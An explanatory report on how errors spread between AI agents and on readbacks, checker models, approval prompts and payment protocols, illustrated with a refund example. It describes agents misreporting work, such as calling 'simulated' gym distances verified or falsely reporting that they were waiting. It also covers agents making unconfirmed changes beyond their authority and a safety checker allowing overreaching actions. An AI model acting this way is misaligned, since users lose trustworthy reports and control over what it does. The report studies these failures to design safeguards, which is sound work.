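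Even if nobody could read the handoff, the payments agent would still need an ordinary tool call to send the money, and software could check that call against Alice's request.

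## When one agent passes on an error, do the other agents catch it?

Other agents sometimes catch the error, but in the experiments so far they miss most of them. A later agent can correct a mistake only if it has something to compare the message with, and agents often ignore contradicting evidence even when they have it. In one experiment with a small model, only about one in ten agents that received a wrong answer from another agent ended up with the right one.

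### A simple model of a chain

Suppose a message passes along a chain of agents, and each one rewrites it for the next. At every step, the agent makes a correct message wrong with probability e and puts a wrong message right with probability c. If the message is wrong with probability p before a step, the probability afterwards is:

p(next) = p(1 − c) + (1 − p)e

The first term covers wrong messages that stay wrong and the second covers correct messages that go wrong. In a long enough chain, corrections and new errors balance, and p settles at e/(e + c).

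The table shows the share of messages that are wrong if each agent spoils 2% of the correct ones (e = 2%).

| Share of wrong messages corrected at each step (c) | After 5 steps | After 10 steps | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 18% | 100% |
| 5% | 9% | 15% | 29% |
| 50% | 4% | 4% | 4% |

These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that weak correction does little for a short chain. If e were halved to 1% and no agent corrected anything, about 10% of messages would be wrong after ten steps, fewer than if e stayed at 2% and agents corrected one error in twenty.

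A readback lowers e because the sender can catch a mistake before the message goes further. On the American tapes, controllers corrected about two thirds of wrong readbacks. If agents did as well at every step, e would fall from 2% to about 0.7%. With no later correction, about 6% of messages would then be wrong after ten steps.

In practice, the steps are dependent, and e and c vary. The first handoff can be much riskier than later ones, as it was in Xu and colleagues' tests. A phrase that misleads one agent may also mislead the next. If the first handoff leaves out a limit, c is close to zero for that limit unless a later agent sees Alice's request.

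### Planting errors in six kinds of team

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, planted errors in teams of agents that were answering questions with facts from several Wikipedia articles. Depending on the team, the agents worked in sequence, voted, debated, reported to a supervisor, revised their work after feedback or all exchanged messages (a "mesh"). The researchers ran each kind of team with three Qwen models of different sizes.

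The loss of accuracy depended mostly on how many agents received the error. Average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when the error was in the input that all the agents shared, but by only about 2 to 4 points when one agent received it.

The larger fall makes sense because agents with the same false information have no reason to disagree. If an orchestrator sends an incorrect limit of $2,000 to a payments agent, a record-keeping agent and a checker, all three can agree on it. This resembles a hearback Type II error in aviation, in which the pilot correctly repeats a controller's mistake.

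The teams often answered wrongly even without a planted error, and some of the false facts may not have mattered to the final answer, so the smaller fall in accuracy doesn't mean that the other agents caught nearly every error planted in one place. The arrangement of the team also made a large difference. With one model, a shared error cut the mesh team's accuracy from 38% to 8%, but the feedback team's only from 34% to 28%.

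Yu and colleagues also tried to predict how far an error would spread:

1. They ran the same question with and without the planted error.
2. Another language model scored how much each agent's input and output differed between the two runs.
3. From these scores, they estimated how strongly each agent passed on a difference it received.
4. They combined the estimates along the paths that messages took through the team.

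The predictions ranked the test conditions well. Their rankings had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, compared with 0.47 for a method that ignored the paths. They were much less useful for estimating the size of the effect. On a scale from 0 to 1, they were off by 0.22 to 0.24 on average, hardly better than the simpler method's 0.25 to 0.26. A designer could use them to find the most fragile arrangement, but not to estimate how many refunds would go wrong.

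The method also helped the researchers decide which agent should receive extra evidence. Giving relevant documents to that one agent raised accuracy by an average of 19 points compared with giving no documents, and used 16% more tokens (the units of text that models process). This fits the idea that teams correct themselves better when they receive correct information from outside.

### How errors travel through failed runs

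Errors that arise naturally can spread long before anyone sees their effects. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. The first error typically appeared 18% of the way through a run, and the wrong belief passed through a median of five hops before the failure became visible.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the failure. Agents acted on this evidence in only 7 of these runs. In 19, they acknowledged it but carried on, and in 41, an agent had the evidence in its input but never mentioned it. One checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

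An agent, a tool or a verifier flagged a problem in 29 runs, but the flag came from an agent other than the one at fault or its orchestrator in only 3 of them. Agents responded in 34 runs, usually by trying again or making a new plan. None of these responses completely removed the error, and only four removed part of it. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

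Ten of the failures began when a manager gave its team a garbled or substituted task description. The agents that did the work never saw the original question, so they could have checked one another carefully and still answered the wrong one.

Wang and colleagues also describe a run in which an agent failed to check the addressee. It needed to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some files were. Instead of finding him in the company chat, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. It then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Readbacks include a call sign to expose this kind of mistake, but here checking the recipient's name would have been enough.

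The study cannot show how often agents catch errors, because it includes only failed runs. If an agent corrected a mistake and the task succeeded, the run was not in the sample. Another limitation is that Claude annotated the runs. In the runs with a human label for the decisive mistake, Claude placed the error's origin within one step of that label 59% of the time, though the two labels measure slightly different things.

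The annotators also applied failure labels from an earlier taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), which groups failures into problems with the system's design, misalignment between agents and gaps in checking the finished task. They gave the label "incorrect verification" to 44 of the failed runs. Of these, 16 began with a wrong decision, 16 with a fabrication and 6 with a corrupted handoff, so adding a verifier would not help equally in all of them. When the handoff is corrupted, a verifier that compares the answer with it will approve the wrong work, but one that has the user's request may notice the difference.

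### What a wrong message does to its receiver

An experiment in *Beyond Final Accuracy* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough value for c. Three copies of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, first answered each question separately. One copy then read another's reasoning and answer, and could revise its own. The researchers knew which copies had first answered correctly, so they could see whether a message had helped or harmed.

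The table covers cases where the sender was wrong. The last two rows combine the researchers' published rates, weighted by how often the receiver started out right.

| | Medical exam | School science | School maths | Graduate science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receivers that started right and stayed right | 42% | 35% | 52% | 47% |
| Receivers that started wrong and became right | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.4% |
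| All receivers that ended up right (c) | 9% | 8% | 12% | 11% |
| The same receivers after a second look with no message | 23% | 23% | 21% | 22% |

So c was about 10% in this experiment. If e were 2%, about 12% of messages would be wrong after ten steps. These receivers were about twice as likely to end up right when they reconsidered the question alone, so the wrong message also did harm.

On the medical exam, when a sender with the right answer included its reasoning, 80% of the receivers that had been wrong switched to the right answer. Wrong reasoning was also persuasive, and led 58% of the receivers that had been right to switch to a wrong answer. When senders gave only their answers, these figures were 39% and 20%.

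Telling receivers to be stricter made them better at resisting wrong reasoning but worse at accepting correct reasoning, without clearly improving the overall result. The researchers asked receivers to test each outside claim against the problem, then check their own reasoning, and rely only on the claims that passed. On the medical exam, 67% of receivers that started with the right answer kept it after reading wrong reasoning, up from 42%. But only 57% of those that started with a wrong answer corrected it after reading correct reasoning, down from 80%. The average of the two success rates barely changed, from 61% to 62%.

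More capable models would probably start with the right answer more often, so these rates may not apply to them. But unlike a receiver in this experiment, which had the question and could work out the answer, a payments agent handling a refund cannot work out Alice's limit by reasoning.

A receiver can pass on an error, correct it or override a correct message. In *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026) try to predict these outcomes separately for each exchange. Their model estimates one effect for when the sender is right and another for when it is wrong. It weights the two effects by the sender's estimated risk of error and adds them to other signs that the receiver is unsure. In a chain, the result becomes the sender's risk at the next step.

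The formula above gives every exchange the same e and c, so it cannot distinguish a receiver that copied an error from one that rejected it. Ganguly and colleagues' model can, in principle, because it takes both messages as input. They measured how well it ranked wrong final answers above right ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In chains of small Qwen models, including the risk from earlier steps raised the average score only from 0.631 to 0.655. A model this weak probably shouldn't decide which payments to block, though it could help choose which ones to examine first. It can also assess an exchange only after the receiver has replied, so software would have to hold any tool call until the assessment was done.

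### Copies of a model share mistakes

A second agent is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. The results from Li and colleagues imply that copies of the same model often get the same questions wrong. On school maths questions, each copy was wrong about 5% of the time. When one copy was wrong, a second was also wrong 78% of the time, compared with the 5% expected if their mistakes were independent. On the medical exam, the corresponding figures were 79% and 31%.

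This greatly weakens a check that has one copy solve the problem again. On the maths questions, two copies were both wrong about 4.2% of the time, compared with 0.3% if their mistakes had been independent. Their wrong answers might still have differed, which would have warned a person of a problem. Copies may be wrong together less often when they read a plain refund request, because the medical and maths questions are not instructions and some are too hard for the model.

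Using a different model as the checker should help, but different models can have the same weakness. Yang, Deen and colleagues (*Prospective Interpretation Risk*, 2026) sent identical questions to five open models from different families. The models misidentified the task at very different rates, but the most important warning sign for all five was a question that did not specify what kind of answer was needed. If Alice writes "limit 20000" without a currency or unit, a checker from another company may still make the same guess as the payments agent.

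### Can one agent listen to another's readback?

Literature searches found no direct test of a full readback between agents, in which the receiver restates an instruction and the sender confirms or corrects it. Related work covers parts of this exchange.

Yang and colleagues come closest to testing whether a receiving agent understands what it is being asked. For example, "Who designed this building?" asks for a person's name, so an agent that replies "an architect" has answered a different question. The researchers showed each model a question and asked it to choose between the intended task, a similar but wrong task, and "None of these/unclear". Across 6,629 questions, the models failed to choose the intended task 1.7% to 10.7% of the time.

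No sender acted on the choices, so the experiment had a kind of readback but no hearback. The format itself also caused errors, since most of the worst model's excess errors involved the last option on the list. A model restating the task in its own words would not have that problem, but its reply would be harder for software to compare with the request.

A model can identify its task correctly and still do it wrong, so a payments agent's tool call would need checking even after a correct restatement. Each model in the study identified the task in one call and did it in another, and the two calls might have interpreted the question differently. In 32% of the cases where a model identified the wrong task, its answer was still correct.

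Clearer wording prevented many of the errors. In a test on 1,579 questions, another model rewrote the messages to remove likely sources of confusion, and the share of wrong choices fell from 4.16% to 2.31%. In 97% of the messages it changed, the model kept the question and added a line stating the expected output. Cardosi and colleagues similarly advise pilots to say "heading" or "flight level" along with the number.

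Yang and colleagues also let the sender ask a test question before sending the message, to identify the receiving model. Asking every time lowered the error rate only from 3.84% to 3.80%, because knowing the model rarely changed which wording was best. The test question was not about the message itself, so this result is weak evidence about how well a readback would work.

*GenCoord* (2026) describes how two agents agree on who will do what. One proposes a commitment that lists each agent's tasks. The other can either accept it by referring to the proposal or submit a matching commitment of its own. Accepting by reference resembles a WILCO because it identifies the proposal without repeating it. Submitting a matching commitment is closer to a readback because software can compare the two lists. But *GenCoord* is about how agents form commitments, and the two lists will still match if both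 agents make the same mistake.

Language models can help check whether an instruction has been repeated correctly. In an example from Deng and colleagues, a controller tells flight CHH 7566 to hold short of a runway, and the pilot repeats the instruction but gives the call sign as "CHH 75". The model labels the readback incorrect, as the researchers do, while a second classifier labels it incomplete. In another example, a pilot gives all the right information in an unusual order, and the model labels the reply non-standard rather than incorrect. An orchestrator would need to make similar distinctions, or it would keep interrupting the payments agent over harmless changes of wording.

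It would also have to compare the restatement with Alice's message, because a comparison with the handoff would miss the orchestrator's mistakes. A useful experiment would test both comparisons and count any correct instructions that the discussion made wrong, because Li and colleagues' results suggest that a sender might defer to a confident but mistaken receiver.

### What a checker loses when it sees only a report

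A checker model may judge work correctly when it sees the full record but incorrectly when it sees only part of it. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, tested this by keeping the agents' work the same and changing only what the checker saw. They used seven models as checkers, on tasks from four sets of agent records.

The tests hid information in three ways. In the delegation test, the checker saw a request to another agent and the result it returned, but not the work in between. In another test, several small operations appeared as one large one. In the third, a marker replaced the older part of the history. Using a marker is harsher than using a written summary, which might have kept some of the missing facts.

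In cases they judged correctly with the full record, checkers gave a wrong verdict or no usable verdict 31% of the time when they could not see the delegated work, 31% when they saw several operations as one, and 20% when they could not see the older history.

The difference matters, as the results for operations shown as one illustrate:

| How the checker worked | Wrong verdict | No verdict |
|---|---|---|
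| Judged the record directly | 15.8% | 0.7% |
| First cited its evidence and asked whether it was enough | 10.6% | 24.0% |
| Cited its evidence, then audited its own judgment | 9.4% | 39.9% |

The more careful methods lost more correct judgments overall, but mainly because the checkers declined to decide. Declining is the safer way to fail if the payment software holds a refund whenever the checker gives no verdict, although someone then has to deal with the delays. The percentages are not perfectly comparable because each covers only the cases that method judged correctly from the full record, and these were not always the same cases.

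Restoring the full record recovered 85.5% of the lost judgments but caused the loss of 5.2% of those that had survived. In a smaller test with two of the models, asking the checker again without new information recovered 23% to 33% of the losses. Restoring the order and names of the actions, but not their details, recovered 34% to 54%, and restoring the exact record recovered 74% to 83%.

A checker for Alice's refund therefore needs to see her request and the exact tool call, not just the payments agent's report that it "applied the approved limit".

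### When checking is nobody's particular job

Agents may also see a problem and leave it to someone else. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams on tasks that required a choice between safety and cost. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both.

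Each team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. The manager split the program into eight parts, one for each programmer. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the test, the team's program caught about 17 fewer of the 28 sepsis cases in the test set than the single agent's program did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was 35 or 36 points with two versions of Opus, and about 1 and 5 points with two less capable models.

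More capable models did not always have wider gaps. When the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A company therefore can't predict how a team of agents will behave just by testing one copy of its model.

In the sepsis task, the researchers found that the teams were less likely to test the whole program, to discover that it missed patients, and to fix it once they knew. The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the psychological term for people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could also deal with it. Nobody had the job of making sure the finished program was safe, and each programmer had a reason to stay within its own part, since an agent that freely changes other agents' work can also cause harm.

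The table compares several arrangements with the ordinary team, after allowing for differences between models. The last column gives the share of the improvement that the researchers could explain by whether an agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 24 points | 84% |
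| Group chat | 13 points (could be chance) | 74% |
| Safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Safety document | 15 points | 6% |
| Safety lead and safety document | 32 points | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers. The manager made it responsible for the safety of the whole program and let it change any file. The safety document, which the manager gave to every programmer, stated the safety requirements. The document seems to have worked mainly by making each programmer more cautious, since it did not lead teams to test more or find more problems. Combining the lead and the document was the most reliable remedy on both programming tasks, although with one model it only partly closed the gap on the news recommender.

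Other remedies did not reliably help. The researchers had programmers review one another's work, gave each programmer its own reviewer, asked reviewers to look specifically for safety problems, and told every programmer that it was personally responsible for the whole program. None of these closed the gap on the sepsis task.

The safety lead is in a similar position to the controller, who has a duty to catch errors that other crews may notice only by chance. In the refund system, the closest equivalent would be one agent that has Alice's original request, is responsible for the final payment and can stop it.

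Srinivasan and colleagues found a similar pattern when teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. The gap was clearest with Opus 4.1, and adding an independent ethics lead to that model's team raised its proposals' ethics score above the single agent's. But the study used only Anthropic's models, and each safety lead ran on the same model as the rest of its team, so it may share their misreadings.

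## What does a person check when asked to approve an agent's action?

An approval prompt lets a person accept or refuse an agent's tool call before it runs. The person can check the exact action, such as a payment and its amount, but does not see the messages between agents that led to it. They can therefore catch a wrong number but will rarely notice that a condition is missing. The prompt also helps only if the person reads it. In an experiment by Anthropic, 86% of 1,053 paid testers approved a dangerous command.

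### From proposal to payment

Suppose Alice's company lets its agents prepare refunds but requires her approval before any money moves. A refund then goes through four steps:

1. The payments agent proposes a tool call that contains the order number (81), the amount ($120) and the customer's account.
2. The application that runs the agent holds the call and shows it to Alice.
3. Alice approves or refuses it.
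4. If she approves, the application sends the call to the payment system, which issues the refund. If she refuses, the agent may look for another way to finish its task.

The call that Alice reads is the one that runs. This restores the content check that a readback provides, because she can see whether the amount is still right after two agents have handled it. She can also catch her own mistakes. If she typed order 18 when she meant 81, software that compared the call with her request would find nothing wrong, but she might notice the wrong customer's name.

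The prompt also gives some evidence that the agent understood the instruction, because it shows the agent's next action before the agent takes it. But Alice, who gave the instruction, is now the one who commits by accepting. Like a crew that sends WILCO, she accepts without restating anything, so her click doesn't show that she read the prompt. The bystander check is still missing unless the company shows the prompt to a second person.

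Alice still cannot see the handoff. Suppose she had asked for the refund to wait until the customer returned the goods, and the orchestrator left that out. The prompt would show the right order and amount, so she would catch the omission only if she remembered the condition. A colleague approving refunds on her behalf would not know about it. If the agents forgot a step, such as telling the customer, no prompt would appear, because no agent had proposed the action.

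Developers also decide how much of the call to display. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026), which describes a software library for controlling agents, gives a short example of a refund agent whose approval prompt shows only "Refund" and the amount. The approver could not tell from this prompt if the money was going to the wrong order.

### What MCP and A2A require

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) leaves most of these choices to the application. In the revision of 28 July 2026, MCP's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, and that applications ask for confirmation of sensitive operations and show the inputs before sending them. An application can skip all of this and still follow the standard, because the specification uses "SHOULD" and not "MUST".

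The Model Context Protocol overview uses stricter wording, saying that applications "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". This "must" is not binding under the page's own convention, which gives such words their binding meaning only in capitals. The page also says that the protocol itself cannot enforce consent.

The tool's software can also ask the person a question. In the version that Model Context Protocol (2026) describes in its July release post, the tool replies that it needs input, and the application repeats the call with the person's answer attached. Supabase, a database company, wants to use this to ask people to confirm the cost of a new project or a query that would delete data. Such a question may be more useful than one from the agent, since Supabase knows its prices and the agent may not have them.

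The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol covers approval between agents. Version 1.0, which Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026) dates to 12 March 2026, has two states in which an agent pauses its task. An agent uses "input required" when it lacks information, such as the destination of a flight it was asked to book, and "auth required" when it lacks permission, which can include a person's approval of a destructive action. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* allows an agent that receives a request for permission to pause its own task and pass the request to whoever gave it the work.

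In the refund example, the payments agent would pause and ask the orchestrator, which would pause and ask Alice. Each agent normally explains in its own words what needs approval, so the question can lose details before it reaches Alice, just as the instruction can before it reaches the payments agent. Alice may also never see the tool call. As Ghumare explains, A2A assumes that an agent cannot see the internals of the agent it is working with, including its tools.

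It is also unclear what her approval would cover. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) notes that A2A does not define an approval's scope, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. The only limit in a working draft of the standard is that agents must not assume an approval extends to later messages in the same task, unless some other rule allows this. Agents from different companies could therefore interpret a "yes" to one refund differently.

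AGNTCY, which develops identity software for agents, argues that the approver needs to see both the original goal and the specific action. Its approval notification lists the agent making the call, the agent receiving it, and the tool. For a refund, the approver would also need to see the amount.

### When a coding agent asks

Coding agents run many commands, so their users see approval prompts more often than most people. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a checker model decides instead of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in this mode from 14 August, though users can still choose to approve actions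 themselves. If the checker blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI let people either approve a single action or grant permission that lasts for a session or longer.

The checker in auto mode sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the company removes the agent's comments so that the agent cannot persuade the checker to make a bad decision. A subagent receives the orchestrator's instruction as if it were a user's message, so everything in it looks authorised. The checker therefore also reviews the task when the orchestrator delegates it, while the checker can still distinguish the user's request from what the orchestrator added.

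Anthropic tested the checker on 52 real actions that went further than the user wanted, and it allowed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's consent as covering it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite the project's shared history. Approval prompts avoid this problem for the action they display, but clicking "don't ask again" reintroduces it for later actions.

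### Signing the limits in advance

AP2, a protocol for purchases by agents, lets a person approve a payment before the details exist. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two modes. If the user is present, the user sees the final basket and approves it. If not, the user signs an "open mandate", a set of limits that the eventual purchase must meet. (AP2's *core concepts* uses the older names, Cart Mandate and Intent Mandate.)

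Suppose someone wants two concert tickets for at most $150 in total, and the tickets go on sale at three in the morning:

1. The shopping agent works out what the user wants and drafts the limits.
2. A screen that the user can trust displays them, and the user signs. Under AP2, no language model may run this screen.
3. When the tickets go on sale, the agent fills a basket and signs a "closed mandate" for that exact purchase.
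4. The merchant checks the basket against the limits, and the company that supplies the card or other payment credential checks the payment. Both must use fixed code.

The user's step is closer to hearback than an ordinary approval prompt is, because the agent has restated the instruction and the user can correct it before anything happens. If the agent has wrongly written $150 per ticket, the user has one chance to notice before the code starts enforcing that limit.

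A mandate signed by the user also proves who set the limit, unlike a signature on a handoff between agents. But version 0.2 does not cover passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another. It also covers only purchases, not refunds, so Alice's company would have to adapt the idea for its orchestrator and payments agent.

### Getting an explicit "yes"

A rule in τ-bench, a set of tests for customer-service agents, is even closer to a spoken readback. Before an airline agent changes anything in the database, it must "list the action details and obtain explicit user confirmation (yes)". The customer who made the request can then check those details for mistakes.

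In most systems, the rule that an agent must ask for confirmation is only a sentence in its prompt. In October 2026, Sikaroudi tested how well agents follow this rule when customers resist. Language models played the customers. Sikaroudi told them to refuse the first request for confirmation with words like "just do it and stop asking", and to say yes only if the agent asked again. An agent could therefore complete every task by asking twice.

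Sikaroudi compared τ-bench's standard agent with one controlled by software called Concordat. The second agent could always look things up, but Concordat hid the tools for changing bookings unless the customer's latest message contained "yes", "yep" or "yeah".

| Model and agent | Tasks passed | Runs with an unconfirmed change | Unconfirmed changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, standard | 112 of 128 (88%) | 29 (23%) | 50 |
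| Claude Haiku 5.5, Concordat | 105 of 128 (82%) | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-4.1, standard | 20 of 50 (40%) | 13 (26%) | 26 |
| gpt-4.1, Concordat | 22 of 50 (44%) | 0 | 0 |

The zeros follow from the design, because the software that hid the tools used the same test for a "yes" as the violation count. The standard agent's violation rate is more informative. With cooperative customers, the standard Haiku agent never broke the rule in 50 tasks, so an ordinary test would have suggested that the prompt was enough.

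The usual score would not have revealed the problem under pressure either. In the first set of Haiku runs, the standard agent changed a booking without confirmation in 13 tasks, and 8 of these still received full marks because the database happened to end up as expected.

In one gpt-4.1 task, a customer wanted to downgrade a family's flights and answered the agent's summary with "just do it". The standard agent then made a new booking that nobody had asked for. The Concordat agent explained that it needed a clear yes and restated the proposed change. After the customer confirmed, it made the one correct change.

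Enforcing the rule may have reduced task success, but the experiment is too small to tell, and neither difference in the table is statistically significant. In 11 of the 13 Haiku runs that only the standard agent passed, the Concordat agent gave up and transferred the customer to a person. Sikaroudi then instructed the agent to restate the change and ask again. With gpt-4.1, the revised agent transferred 7 customers and the standard agent transferred 11, but because the model also changed, this result can't be credited to the new instructions alone.

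As Sikaroudi notes, the word test would accept "yes, but not that one". It also does not compare the change with the details the agent listed, so a customer could agree to one flight and the agent could book another. A button attached to the exact tool call would solve both problems if the customer read the text next to it.

*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Bueno Momcilovic, 2026) describes a similar check, built for an in-car assistant. Software reviews each action the agent proposes. If the car's policy requires consent, the software searches the conversation for a question that the driver answered with "yes", and blocks the action if it finds none. For example, the agent must ask before opening a window more than 25% while the air conditioning is on.

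The consent check was one of 25 fixed checks, which ran alongside other rules and a checker model, so its separate effect is unknown. The whole system succeeded in all three attempts on 53.3% of the 30 test tasks, compared with 50% for the baseline. It did worst on ambiguous requests, at 40%. Bouchekir and colleagues explain that code can establish whether the agent asked and got a "yes", but not whether it should have asked. The system took 19.2 seconds per turn, compared with 3.2 for the baseline.

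### Do people read the prompts?

Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of approval prompts, and by August 2026 the share was 97%. Most of the commands were probably harmless, and a careful reader would have approved those too, so the high rate does not show that users approve by habit.

The approval rate is a poor test of attention when dangerous commands are rare. If 10 commands in 1,000 are dangerous, someone who reads every prompt and refuses only those 10 approves 99% of commands, while someone who approves everything without looking approves 100%. To tell them apart, researchers need to know which commands deserved a refusal.

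Anthropic did this in its experiment with the 1,053 testers. While they worked on a coding task, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode's checker blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. In 800 cases the checker blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in 6 cases it allowed a command that the tester had refused.

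Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They may have begun approving out of habit, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the people who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

Anthropic was also deciding whether to make auto mode the default, and the testers were working in a test environment with no project of their own to lose. Developers may take more care with their own files, but even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

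Rarity alone cannot explain the low figure, because wrong readbacks are rare too and controllers still corrected about two thirds of those on the American tapes. Controllers are trained and legally required to listen, and they are comparing a few words with an instruction they gave seconds earlier, whereas a Claude Code user has to work out what an unfamiliar command would do.

Sometimes the approval prompt doesn't give a person enough information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of the reports, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. One prompt asked for permission to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code is in that file. Reading the prompt more carefully would not have helped, so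 approving it is not a considered decision, but it is not quite a habit either.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Plans are easier to read and come up less often, but people may also reject a safe plan just because they want something else. Still, the comparison suggests that the same users don't approve everything they see. An agent's plan is also closer to a readback than a single command is, because it shows how the agent understood the whole request.

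Experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often, according to earlier usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Some of them may have stopped approving each action and instead watch the work and step in when it looks wrong. This works for actions they can stop or undo in time, but a sent payment often can't be reversed.

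Software should therefore be careful about what it infers from an approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than growing trust. If Alice approves 40 refunds in a row, the system should not conclude that she no longer wants to see them.

### Fewer questions or broader review?

One response to fatigue is to ask only about actions with serious consequences. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) studies a version in which people without a software background write reusable rules in plain language, organised around consequences such as spending money, sending messages and deleting data. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that prompts also show whether an action can be undone. An engineer profiled in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* already divides work similarly, running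 three or four sessions without prompts but switching to manual review for work that affects other teams.

The argument for broad review is that nobody can reliably tell in advance which actions are serious. For example, "python3 setup.py" would pass most filters. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that an agent can also act outside its task while staying within its permissions. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully.

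However, one person cannot review every tool call and message from a large team of agents. Suppose 50 agents each make 40 tool calls and send 10 messages an hour. If a person needs 5 seconds to read a call and 30 seconds to read a message, one hour of the team's work takes about seven hours to review. The company would need seven people reading without a break, and each would pass 50 prompts in the first few minutes.

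Asking less often does not necessarily catch more errors. Suppose 10 of those 2,000 tool calls are dangerous, and a checker model flags suspicious calls. The table uses Anthropic's figures for people and for auto mode, including auto mode's 0.4% false-alarm rate on employees' tool calls. The figures come from separate tests, so the results are only illustrative.

| Who decides | Prompts per hour | Dangerous calls stopped, out of 10 |
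|---|---|---|
| People review every call and catch 13.6% | 2,000 | 1.4 |
| People review every call and catch 5%, as after 50 prompts | 2,000 | 0.5 |
| Checker selects calls, and a person catches 17% | 17 | 1.5 |
| Checker selects calls, and a person catches 90% | 17 | 8.0 |
| Checker blocks calls without asking | 0 | 8.9 |

If the person reads the 17 selected prompts no better than Anthropic's testers read theirs early in a session, the company saves time but gains almost nothing else. A larger benefit would require people to read rare prompts much more carefully, and the experiment did not test whether they do. In this example, about half of the selected calls would be dangerous, which might keep the reader alert. But if only one call in 2,000 were dangerous, eight of the nine prompts an hour would be false alarms.

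The *MasDrift* tests counted every request for confirmation as a successful interception, but people who responded like Anthropic's testers would have approved most of those requests.

For a large team, it is probably better to block clearly forbidden actions without asking and save the prompts for decisions that only a person can make. Each prompt should show the person's original words beside the proposed call. Alice could let refunds of up to $200 go through without a prompt and approve larger ones herself. She would get few enough prompts to read each one, and a $2,000 refund would stand out. But a $120 refund to the wrong customer would also go through, so something other than Alice would have to check the order number.

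## Which checks can software make without a person?

Software can check that a refund is for order 81 and no more than $200, and it applies the same check to every refund. It can also confirm that a message arrived unchanged and that an approval came from Alice. But software applies only the rules it has, so it will miss a condition that an agent copied wrongly or that nobody wrote down.

### Seven checks, from receipt to result

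The table starts with the check that establishes the least. The last column shows which part of a readback, or of the controller's work after it, each check comes closest to replacing.

| Check | What it establishes for the refund | What it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery receipt | The handoff reached the payments agent | Delivery |
| Sender identity | The orchestrator sent the handoff, and a signed reply came from the payments agent | Addressee |
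| Unaltered content | Nobody changed the handoff on the way | Content |
| Valid format | The amount is a whole number of cents | Content, and a little of understanding |
| Evidence for claims | Alice did approve refunds up to $200 | Nothing, since pilots take a controller's authority on trust |
| Agreement with the requirements | The proposed payment is for order 81 and at most $200 | Content and understanding |
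| Observed result | $120 left the account, once | Commitment, which the controller checks on radar |

Two functions of the readback have no row, because the software would enforce Alice's own mistakes and no bystander overhears the agents.

### Why perfect delivery does not ensure the right outcome

Network designers have faced a similar problem. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) considers a program that copies a file from computer A to computer B. The file can change when A reads it from disk, when software copies it in memory, when it crosses the network or when B writes it to disk, so a network that delivers every bit unchanged prevents only one of these four kinds of error.

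"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" recommends a check after the transfer. B reads the copy back from its disk, calculates a checksum and sends it to A, which compares it with the checksum of the original. If the two differ, the program starts the transfer again. Like the North Atlantic route check, this tests what the receiver has stored rather than the message as it arrived. The end-to-end argument is that only the programs at the two ends have the information needed to make such a check complete.

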